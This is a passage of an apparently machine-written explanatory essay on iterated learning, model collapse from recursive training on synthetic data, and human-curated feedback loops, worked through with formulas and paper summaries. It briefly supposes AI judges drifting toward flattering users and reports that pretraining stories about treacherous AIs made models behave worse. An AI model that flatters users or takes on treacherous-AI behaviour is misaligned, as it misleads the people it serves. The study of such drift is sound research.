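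For AI models, independence is the hardest condition to meet, because models that learn from the same data by the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in each generation, in addition to their independent errors, all the models have a 1% chance of flipping their answer to a given question together. No vote within the generation can catch this, because the models agree. Even if voting removes every independent error, the majority answer behaves like the relay with δ = 0.01 and is wrong 9% of the time after ten generations.

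### A line of Bayesian learners

Mistakes that all the models share are often not random, and may be biased in the same direction in every generation. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of this kind to explain how languages change when each generation learns from the speech of the last, a process called iterated learning.

Every learner starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each possible language before the learner hears anything. The learner then hears some utterances and applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each language's prior probability by the probability of those utterances in that language. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior. The learner picks one language at random according to the posterior and speaks it, and the next learner learns from those utterances.

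Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of finding a given language in the chain converges to its prior probability. Neither the first speaker's language nor the amount of data each learner hears affects this long-run probability, as long as the chain can get from any language to any other. The prior in this model is a precise version of a learner's inductive bias.

The core of the proof is that the prior reproduces itself. Suppose the languages in one generation already follow the prior, P(h), where h is a language and d is a set of utterances. The next learner then hears each d exactly as often as the prior would lead it to expect, and averaging the posterior over all the possible utterances gives

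Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h),

where both sums run over d. Standard results on Markov chains guarantee that the chain approaches this distribution from any start. Intuitively, the original data enter the chain once, and the prior acts on it in every generation.

Take two languages, A and B, with prior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner hears one utterance, which fits the speaker's language 90% of the time and the other language 10%. Suppose the current speaker uses B.

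- With probability 0.9 the learner hears an utterance that fits B. The posterior probability of B is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69.
- With probability 0.1 the learner hears one that fits A. The posterior probability of B is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 0.03.

Overall, the learner adopts B with probability 0.63 and switches to A with probability 0.37. The same calculation for a speaker of A gives a 0.09 chance of switching to B. Griffiths and Kalish show that the speed of convergence depends on 1 minus the two switching probabilities, which is 0.53 here. In each generation, the distance from the prior shrinks to 53% of what it was. A chain that starts in B is therefore still in B after n generations with probability

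0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53ⁿ.

That is 0.63 after one generation, 0.43 after two and 0.23 after five, close to the final value of 0.2.

More data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If each learner hears three utterances instead of one, the factor rises from 0.53 to 0.87. The chain is then in B with probability 0.59 after five generations and 0.25 after twenty.

The result depends on learners picking at random from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always choose the most probable language, and find that the outcome then depends on both the prior and the amount of information each generation passes on. In the example, an utterance that fits B makes B the more probable language, at 0.69, so these learners adopt whichever language the utterance fits. Their chain is identical to the relay with δ = 0.1 and ends at 50–50, as if there were no prior. But if the prior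 for A were 0.95, A would remain more probable after any single utterance, so every learner would adopt A and B would vanish in one generation.

### Learners who also observe the world

Griffiths and Kalish assume that a language implies nothing about which events are likely in the world. Perfors and Navarro (2011) drop this assumption in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*. In their version, each learner observes a fresh sample of events as well as the previous speaker's words for them, and the events make some languages more plausible than others. The chain then converges approximately to the average of the posteriors that learners would form from the events alone. This average depends on both the prior and the structure of the world, and the world has more influence when each learner sees more events. The derivation requires each learner's sample of events to be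 representative.

Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with chains of 20 people. Each person learned made-up words for some of a set of 36 squares that varied in size and shade, then named all 36. The next person learned from those answers. The first person in every chain saw 36 random words. In some chains the squares fell into two clear groups by size, in others they fell into two groups by shade, and in the control chains they varied evenly in both.

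By the end, the words mostly matched the groups. The researchers scored how closely the final words matched a division by size or by shade, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The size chains averaged 0.70 for size and 0.08 for shade, and the shade chains averaged 0.07 for size and 0.70 for shade. In the control chains, both scores were close to 0. Each condition had only two chains, so the figures are rough, but the difference between conditions is large.

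The squares are an outside signal that enters in every generation. They kept the chains tied to the structure of the squares but did not preserve the first person's words. A chain of AI models that keeps receiving new facts could likewise stay accurate about the world while losing the human judgments it started with.

### Tests on language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of this type with GPT-4. They never retrained the model, so every step used the same weights and, presumably, the same prior. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and used it as the man's age in the next prompt. Each task had 100 chains of 12 steps.

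The distribution of answers settled within the 12 steps on every task, after an estimated 1 to 11. The lifespan chains started from a seed of 150 years and settled after about two steps, while the chains about film earnings took about eleven. Most of the final distributions resembled those from earlier experiments with people. One exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

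If these distributions are GPT-4's priors, they should help to predict its other answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. For switching on, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. For switching off, the recovered prior had the higher correlation, 0.79 against 0.72, but its typical error was slightly larger. This support is modest, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the method depends on GPT-4 behaving approximately like a Bayesian learner, which remains uncertain. The experiment shows more clearly that a chain's output can stop depending on its starting point within a few steps when each step passes on only one or two numbers.

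Training changes a model's weights, so it needs a separate test. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations, training each generation on 50,000 passages from the previous one. They restarted from the same base model each time, so only the text passed down the chain. This matches the theory, in which every learner begins with the same prior.

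The language became more regular, as expected if the models are biased towards simple patterns. On a set of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten. German and Turkish also became more regular. Among English sentence constructions, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

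Losing rare forms is weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because any process that copies from a limited sample will tend to lose them. A better test is whether chains with different starting points end up in the same place. Guo and colleagues started some chains from ordinary text and others from artificial text with no irregular forms, then measured how consistently the models used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. The two sets of chains began at 0.41 and 0.52, rose slightly at first, and ended close together at 0.31 and 0.33. This fits convergence to a shared prior, but the score in the chains that started from ordinary text was still falling quickly between the seventh and tenth generations, so they had probably not settled.

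Filtering the text helped only when the filter brought in relevant information. Keeping a random 70% of the passages left the final score at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated as most informative and consistent held the score at 0.48. The larger model supplied outside information, so these chains were partly open. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. Guo and colleagues describe the link between their training and Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence, and they tested only fairly small models.

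Neither experiment measured values, so applying the theory to them is an extrapolation, though a direct one. If a base model tends to flatter its users, and each generation learns from a limited number of its predecessor's judgments, the chain should drift toward flattery even if the first human labels penalised it.

### Drift into noise and drift toward a bias

A developer can detect drift into noise without asking anyone, by running two separate chains from the same human labels. With δ = 0.1, two relays agree on only 55% of judgments after five links, barely more than chance. This check can fail completely when learners share a bias. If the prior for A is 0.99, two chains that have settled will agree 98% of the time, whether or not A is right.

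Voting has the same weakness. It protected the layered network because the errors there were independent and had no preferred direction. In the example with the 0.8 prior, a single settled chain is in A 80% of the time. A majority vote among three such chains picks A 90% of the time, so voting makes the result worse if people actually hold B.

Human input still works against a bias, but its effect depends on how much evidence learners get on each question. Suppose again that people hold B, and that with probability r a learner hears its one utterance from a person instead of from its predecessor. Then r = 15% raises the long-run probability of B from 20% to only 32%, and r = 50% raises it to 49%. Even if every learner hears a person, the probability is just 63%, because one utterance often fails to outweigh the prior. Three utterances from people in every generation bring it to 89%. A biased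 learner may therefore need several consistent readings of the same question before it accepts the answer, whereas one perfect human reading was enough to fix a judgment in the relay.

A bias can also help. If people hold A, a chain that starts at B because of wrong labels will reach A with 80% probability without new human input. The correction comes from information already in the prior. A language model's prior comes largely from pretraining on human text, so a developer who restarts each generation from the same base model brings retained human data back into the chain.

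The endpoint of such a chain therefore depends on what the base model learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues in effect changed a model's prior when they added documents about well-behaved AIs to its pretraining text. In a Bayesian chain, a better prior affects every generation that starts from it, while better labels in the first generation lose their influence within a few generations unless someone renews them.

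## Models trained on earlier models' text, and how much human text must be kept

The most closely studied AI chains are those in which language models train on text that earlier models wrote. Several groups have tried to work out how much human data prevents model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety that can result from this training. Their answers range from none to most of the training set. The groups disagree because they define collapse differently and make different assumptions about what happens to old data.

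### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a set as large as the original, and repeated the process.

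The team measured each generation's perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When later generations trained without any original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or about half a bit of extra uncertainty per token. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the run without original text kept most of what the first model had learned. The text still got visibly worse, though. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

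Every generation started from a model that had already learned from the real articles, and the prompts were always real text, which probably softened the decline. The team's use of beam search probably made the decline steeper, because beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over unusual wording.

### Why rare patterns go first

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error. The training method may not find the best fit, the model may be unable to represent the data, and every sample is finite. A perfect learner would avoid the first two errors, but finite sampling alone is enough to remove rare patterns.

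Suppose each generation trains on M passages and reproduces exactly the frequencies it finds in them. A pattern that makes up a share q of the text is missing from the sample with probability (1 − q)^M. If the pattern appears once per training set on average, that probability is 37%. When the pattern is missing, the next model gives it zero probability, and no later generation can bring it back. If the pattern survives, its count has still changed at random, and it can be lost from the next sample in the same way. For large M, the chances of loss are as follows.

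| Average occurrences in the first training set | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never |

Overall variety hardly changes in the meantime. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse the same process in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* and measure variety by the chance that two random draws differ. On average, this chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation. With M = 50,000 passages, it falls by only 0.02% in ten generations, while most patterns that began with one occurrence disappear.

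If the chain runs long enough without human data, only one option survives. Seddik and colleagues prove that each option's chance of surviving equals its initial share. If 95% of writers answer a question one way and 5% the other, 19 chains in 20 eventually produce only the majority answer, and one in 20 produces only the minority answer. This outcome differs from those of the noisy relay, which ended in a coin toss, and the Bayesian learners, which ended at their prior.

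Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. Applying this simple model to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But Seddik and colleagues point out that any one context has far fewer examples. Their simulations suggest that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so the variety of answers to a question that appears in 100 passages may last only tens of generations.

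### Replacing old data and accumulating it

In most early experiments, each generation's text replaced the text before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that data on the internet accumulate instead, and show that accumulation changes the result.

Their mathematical model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d known inputs plus random noise of variance σ². Each generation fits the weights to its training examples, then uses them to generate T new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise. If the new examples replace the old ones, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds its own. The expected squared error after n generations is

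n × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Now suppose that each generation trains on everything so far, including the T original examples. The fitted weights wₙ are then the average of the weights that the n batches would give separately. Batch n + 1 comes from the current model, so on its own it would give wₙ plus a random error eₙ₊₁. The new average is

wₙ₊₁ = (nwₙ + wₙ + eₙ₊₁)/(n + 1) = wₙ + eₙ₊₁/(n + 1).

Each batch therefore shifts the weights by its own error divided by the number of batches. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error is

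(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but the latest model generates all of it. The error then grows logarithmically with n. The table gives all three errors as multiples of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
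|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By generation 100 the original examples make up only 1% of the accumulated data, yet the error is just 63% higher than at the start. The share of human data can fall towards zero as long as the developer keeps all the human data. On average, however, no later model is better than the first. Every synthetic batch derives from the same T examples, so by the data processing inequality it adds no information about the true weights.

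The team also pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With replacement, the loss of a 9-million-parameter model rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by generation 4 and 2.91 by generation 10, a rise in perplexity from about 6 to 18. With accumulation, the loss was 1.74 at generation 4. A 126-million-parameter model showed the same pattern. Later models trained on more text and for more steps, so the slight improvement under accumulation is not evidence of new information. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were also synthetic.

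The way the team sampled text greatly affected the loss. At a low temperature, which favours the most likely words, replacement raised the loss to 9.85 by generation 10, while accumulation still held it at 1.75 in generation 4. This supports the suspicion that beam search worsened the losses in the *Nature* experiment.

Accumulation worked less well for an image model that the team trained on photographs of faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the new faces it generated no longer seemed to include rare details such as glasses. It reproduced glasses accurately when the team gave it photographs of people wearing them to reconstruct, so it could still represent this detail even though it had almost stopped generating it.

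### How a small synthetic share can still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, find harm from even a small proportion of synthetic data. They fit a regression to a mixture in which a fixed share p of the examples is synthetic, and the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. If c² is the average squared gap between that rule's predictions and the true ones, and n is the total number of examples, the error for large n is approximately

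σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With plenty of data, the fitted rule is an average of the right and wrong rules, weighted by their shares of the data, so it is off by a fraction p of the gap between them. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1. With 10% synthetic data, the error cannot fall below 0.01, which a developer using only real data would reach at 100 examples per input. With 1% synthetic data, the limit is 0.0001, which the same developer would reach at 10,000 examples per input, so the contamination matters only for very large datasets.

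Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't make them useful in this model. When real data are plentiful, the best weight for them approaches zero. In a test on short stories, GPT-2 improved more slowly with additional data when a larger share of the data was synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point.

The formula and the π²/6 bound can both hold for the same chain. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the number of original examples and find that the error stays bounded over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues fix the synthetic share and find that the error does not vanish as the dataset grows. These findings are compatible because the bound depends on T, the number of original examples, and adding synthetic data does not lower it.

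Papers also use the word "collapse" for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some refer to error on real data that rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Others refer to changes in the distribution, which may lose variety, lose rare examples, merge or drop groups, or include material that the real data would never contain. Another refers to a change in how much extra data helps.

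In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers reported the rise as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau in the same graph as evidence against collapse.

The average error across chains can also be misleading. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, consider a chain that repeatedly estimates the variance of a bell curve from a fixed number of samples. A few extreme chains make the average squared error grow without limit, while the variance in almost every chain shrinks to nearly zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) therefore argues that what happens in almost every chain is more informative than the expected error.

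Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that web-scale pretraining will not suffer catastrophic or unbounded error, because developers keep their old data, but that some rare data will disappear. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so their conclusion is not independent of it. The prediction about error depends on developers keeping old data, which is easy to confirm for pretraining text but may not hold for later stages of training. There, a developer could well replace last year's model-written examples and labels with new ones from the latest model.

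### How much human data the theory requires

In the first case, a developer keeps a fixed set of N human examples of what follows some context, and in each generation adds n examples from the latest model. As before, the learner reproduces frequencies exactly. Seddik and colleagues prove that later models stay close to the first one if n grows no faster than the logarithm of N. With a million human examples, a vocabulary of 65 characters and a limit of 0.1 on the sum of the absolute differences in probability, their bound allows only about five synthetic examples.

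Meeting the bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary, as a rough calculation shows, though it is an illustration and not a published result. With s possible tokens, drawing n synthetic examples adds an average sampling error of at most about √(s/n). Mixing in N human examples then multiplies the total deviation from the first model by n/(N + n). The added error and the dilution balance at a deviation of √(sn)/N. For the same figures, this deviation stays below 0.1 with up to 150 million synthetic examples, or 150 for every human one.

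The dilution works much less well against a bias. If each model shifts the distribution by a small amount b in the same direction, the shift in the training data builds up to about bn/N, where n is the number of synthetic examples and N the number of human ones. That is b when the two numbers are equal, but 150b at the ratio that was safe for random errors. The effect of random errors depends on the number of human examples, while the effect of a consistent bias depends on their share of the training data.

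Seddik and colleagues simulated training on different pools of data, with ten examples per generation. Training on the outputs of several recent models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When they sampled from every earlier generation, including the original data, only one run in 100 collapsed within 500 generations.

A developer may have to delete old human data, for instance under privacy law, but be able to collect more. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study a chain in which each generation trains on n new human examples and m examples from its predecessor, then discards both. The developer gives weight w to the human batch and 1 − w to the synthetic one. Let v be the long-run error, in units of the error from one human batch alone, and let k = n/m. For estimating an average, the error satisfies

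v = w² + (1 − w)²(v + k).

The first term is the sampling error of the human batch. The second is the error inherited from the previous model plus the sampling error of the synthetic batch. Solving for v and minimising it gives the best weight,

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2,

and the minimum error turns out to be the same number.

| Synthetic examples per new human example | Best weight on human data, and resulting error | Error if the developer simply pools the data |
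|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the best weight on the human data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Synthetic data help because the previous model retains information from earlier human batches, and a large synthetic batch transfers that information with little noise. Keeping the human data is better. After ten generations, a developer who had kept every human batch would have an error of 0.1, while one who relied on the previous model to retain that information, using equal amounts of human and synthetic data, would have an error of 0.62.

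He and colleagues extend the formula to a broad family of regression models and to estimating whole distributions. The formula assumes that the estimates have no lasting bias, that the developer can tell human text from model text, and that all the human batches come from the same distribution.

In principle a chain can also do without any human data after the start, provided that each generation passes on enough text. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the first model estimates an average from n real examples, and every later model uses only its predecessor's output. If generation t produces c(t) times the original number of examples, the final error is that of the first model multiplied by

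1 + 1/c(1) + 1/c(2) + …

Doubling the amount of data each generation keeps the total error at 2, and increasing it with the square of t keeps the error at 2.6. If the data grows only in proportion to t, the error increases without limit. Doubling requires 1,024 times the original amount of data by the tenth generation. Biased estimates require even faster growth, and no schedule removes a bias that doesn't shrink with more data.

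*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all of that data traces back to stable sources. Models collapse when data that doesn't trace back to such sources contaminates their training data.

These results mostly concern average error over long chains. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, instead studied the chance of losing a rare group within six generations. Each generation trained on 128 examples, including a fixed number of new, real ones. A chain failed if the most characteristic part of the rare group fell below half its true share. In one test with images of clothing, the rare group made up 20% of the real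 data, and they deliberately distorted the synthetic images between generations. Keeping the risk of failure at 20% required somewhere between 72 and 112 real images per generation, or 56–88% of the training set.

That requirement is far higher than the others because the training sets were tiny and the distortions large. The test also showed that a developer who only counts the images in each category can miss losses within a category. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share.

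Zhang and colleagues can forecast such risks from measurements of a single generation, without running whole chains. On simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts for nine of ten types of model were off by 3–6 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed between generations, the average error was 16 points. A developer of AI judges might want to make similar forecasts, but the tenth case suggests they could be less accurate, because successive judges rarely use the same model and training.

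### What carries over to human values

None of these experiments measured values, so applying their results to values is an extrapolation. They apply most closely to values that people rarely write about. Suppose a religious minority's view of end-of-life care appears in three passages of a training set. According to the earlier table, if nobody keeps the human text, there is a 60% chance that the view is gone after ten generations, while average scores hardly move. Shumailov and colleagues similarly note that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) mentions the broader concern of a continuous narrowing of ideas.

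To catch such a loss, a developer needs separate tests for particular views. The bags suggest that these tests should check each view's substance as well as its presence, because a model might keep mentioning a minority's view long after losing the reasons the minority gives for it.

Preserving the distribution of human text is a different goal from alignment. If 5% of the text about end-of-life care expresses a minority's view, a faithful model expresses that view 5% of the time. A hospital assistant that recommended the minority's practices to a random 5% of patients would match the text but fail almost all of them. It needs to know about the view and ask which patients hold it. A faithful model would also preserve human cruelty and the stories about treacherous AIs that made models behave worse in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Some rare patterns are worth losing, but developers can't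 use the mathematics of collapse to identify them.

Retained data also go out of date. All the calculations above assume that the target stays fixed, but people change their minds and laws change. If 1% of the right verdicts reverse in each generation, a perfectly preserved archive of human verdicts is wrong 9% of the time after ten generations, the same error rate as the noisy relay with δ = 0.01.

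A small extension of the formula from He and colleagues shows how a moving target affects the need for fresh human input. If the true average moves at random between generations, the inherited error includes D, the variance of each move in the same units as v. The best weight on new human data then follows from the same formula, with k + D in place of k. With a fixed target and unlimited synthetic data, this weight approaches zero. If each move is typically as large as the sampling error of one human batch, D is 1 and the best weight is 0.618, even with unlimited synthetic data. Old human data need a similar discount when the target moves, so keeping all of them at equal weight is no longer best.

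New situations are harder to handle than gradual change. For example, an archive of judgments about human assistants contains none about an AI agent that can run a thousand copies of itself. If the archive does not imply an answer, keeping more of it will not provide one, so someone has to ask people for new judgments.

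## Training loops in which people choose among model outputs

Developers can collect new human judgments with little effort by letting people choose among model outputs. The image generator Midjourney produces four images for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the images that users enlarged, so training a model on it also makes use of their choices. Each choice can supply up to 2 bits of information from outside the chain, so the loop is open. Even so, repeated rounds of choosing can remove almost everything except the majority's favourites.

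### How repeated choice changes a model

In a curated loop, a model produces K candidates, a person picks one, and the next generation trains on a large set of such picks. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop with a standard model of choice, known as Bradley–Terry. Every output x has a reward r(x), and a person picks x from the candidates with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). If there are many candidates and the next model reproduces the picks exactly, then

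pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)],

where pₜ(x) is the probability that generation t produces x, and E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over that generation's outputs. Outputs that score above this average become more common, and the rest become rarer.

Suppose a model at first gives answers A and B equally often, and people who see one of each pick A 60% of the time. If A's current share is a and the model offers two candidates, both are A with probability a², and one is A and the other B with probability 2a(1 − a). A's next share is therefore a² + 1.2a(1 − a). If the model offers very many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

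| Rounds | Share of A, two candidates | Share of A, very many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | 98% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.97% |

After 20 rounds the model almost never gives answer B, although 40% of choices between the two would still favour it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The average of exp(r) rises in every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until it reaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero. The model then produces only the starting model's highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions. With many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as one run of RLHF in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight 1/t, which shrinks with each round.

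They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the chooser favoured planes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another run, the chooser favoured images of any class that a classifier could label with confidence. The classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. All the experiments in this section used a formula or classifier in place of people, so they show what the loop does with given preferences, not how real people choose.

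### How much real data holds the loop in place

Mixing real data into each round limits the narrowing, as it does in loops without human choice. In the two-option example with many candidates, suppose the real data are split evenly between A and B. A's share then settles at 59% if real data make up half of each training set, and at 87% if they make up a tenth.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if picks make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, that means more than 75% real data. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In their experiment with the confident classifier, a mixture of two-thirds real images and one-third picks kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose.

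*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which people's tastes also move slightly towards the model's latest output after each round. When training used no real data, simulated users who initially favoured planes raised the share of planes in the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially favoured cats drove the model towards cats. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal whichever one users had favoured at first.

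The 90% figure comes from the experiment, not from the paper's theorem. The theorem guarantees a single outcome from every starting point only if the synthetic share is small enough, which at the experiment's settings means less than about one part in 10 billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants are worst-case values.

They also show that a smaller amount of real data, chosen to favour particular classes, can protect those classes better than a larger amount spread evenly. The goal was to keep each of four classes at 8% or more of the output, although users initially favoured planes. When half of the training set was real images spread evenly over all ten classes, the four classes ended at 5.9–7.7%. When only a third was real but the selection favoured those four classes, they ended at 8.4–11.3%. A developer can use this method only for groups that someone has already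 identified as needing protection.

### When the owner and the public both choose

In practice, a company filters its model's outputs before training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which the company and the public choose in turn. They assume that both have fixed preferences, that each model learns its training data perfectly, and that the original data's share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Under these assumptions, the long-run outcome depends on how the company's highest-reward outputs relate to the public's.

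- If both sides have the same favourites, only those survive. If there is a single favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. An output that one side loves and the other merely likes disappears.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites set the range, and the public's preferences decide which of them survive.

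The reweighting formula supports the first two results, but the third needs a further condition. With many candidates, the owner's and the public's choices each multiply the odds between two outputs by a fixed factor, so the order in which they choose makes no difference. Suppose the owner prefers X to Y by 60 to 40, while the public prefers Y to X by 80 to 20. Each round multiplies the odds of X by 1.5 and then divides them by 4, so Y comes to dominate even though the owner chooses first. The owner prevails only if its preference is stronger than the public's or the public's picks count for less in training. A company that rejects some outputs outright meets this condition, since the public never sees them.

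Falahati and colleagues also tested the loop on GPT-2, a small language model, with preferences about response length. In the test without shared favourites, the public wanted 5–6 words and the responses settled at around 4. The paper gives the owner's range as 3–4 words in one place and 1–3 in another, so the result may show the owner prevailing or a compromise with the public.

The paper also proves that, when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach an outcome that doesn't depend on the starting model.

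### Keeping more than one preference alive

In a follow-up, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) preserve outputs that only one side favours, but the outcome is no longer independent of the starting model. One preference alone now decides each pick, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, whereas both sides previously judged every output.

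They prove that both sets of favourites survive under three conditions. The starting model has to produce some of each. Everything outside the two sets has to lose share in every round, which rules out a compromise that both sides like fairly well. Each side also has to rate the other's favourites much lower than its own. If the gap in reward is Δ, the leakage from one set to the other is about exp(−Δ), and both q and 1 − q have to exceed it. With a gap of 3 on both sides, the leakage is 5%, and a preference that decides 30% of the picks keeps between 26% and 32% of the output. With a gap of 1, the leakage is 37%, and the theorem no longer guarantees that this preference's favourites survive.

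Strong disagreement therefore preserves variety better than mild disagreement. In a simulation with two preferred points on a plane, the model kept both when they were far apart but collapsed to a compromise between them when they were less than about 2 units apart.

On CIFAR-10, one preference left the model with the variety of about one class. Two preferences with equal influence left it with the variety of about three equally common classes, and five preferences with about 5.4. Unequal influence preserved much less variety. A 60–40 split left the equivalent of 2.2 classes, and a 70–30 split left about one, although the theory for well-separated preferences predicts that the smaller side would keep roughly 30% of the output.

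The number of candidates may matter, because the proof assumes that it is very large. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a share m of choosers always picks B if it is on offer, and everyone else always picks A if it is. When B has become rare, with share b, a set of K candidates contains it with probability of about Kb, so its share in the next round is about mKb. B therefore recovers only if mK is greater than 1. If 40% of choosers prefer B, it disappears with two candidates, settles at 32% of the output with four, the number Midjourney offers, and approaches 40% with very many. If only 10% prefer B, it needs more than ten candidates to survive.

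Falahati and colleagues present pluralism as an alternative to human oversight where human data are scarce, but someone still has to decide which preferences count and how often each is applied. Existing datasets rarely reflect a deliberate decision about this. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to the documentation of one collection of rated AI images, most raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Ferbach and colleagues expect a similar bias in JourneyDB. Some of the people choosing may also be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates malicious choices and finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not protect the model from them.

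### When models train on one another's picks

Images that people pick from one model's outputs often end up in another model's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two image generators that exchange outputs. Simulated users of the first prefer warm colours, and users of the second prefer cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half picked from synthetic ones. The researchers then gave the first model 2,000 more picked images per round, which lowered the share of real images from 50% to 40%.

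When the second model supplied no more than 30% of the first model's synthetic images, the extra picks made the first model's outputs warmer, as its users wanted. At the highest share, they made its outputs less warm, because many of the added images came from a model whose users wanted the opposite. A developer who counted only the human choices would have expected an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues argue that human choices can make a model worse overall even when their direct effect is good. The equilibrium in their worked example is unstable, so retraining would move away from it, but the same effect can occur in stable loops. Suppose that people's choices make a model's captions more accurate, which adds 2 points, and slightly more sensational, which subtracts 1. The immediate effect is a gain of 1 point. If an image model trained on the captions then passes back 90% of the sensationalism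 in each round, and none of the accuracy, the penalty grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points, for a net loss of 8.

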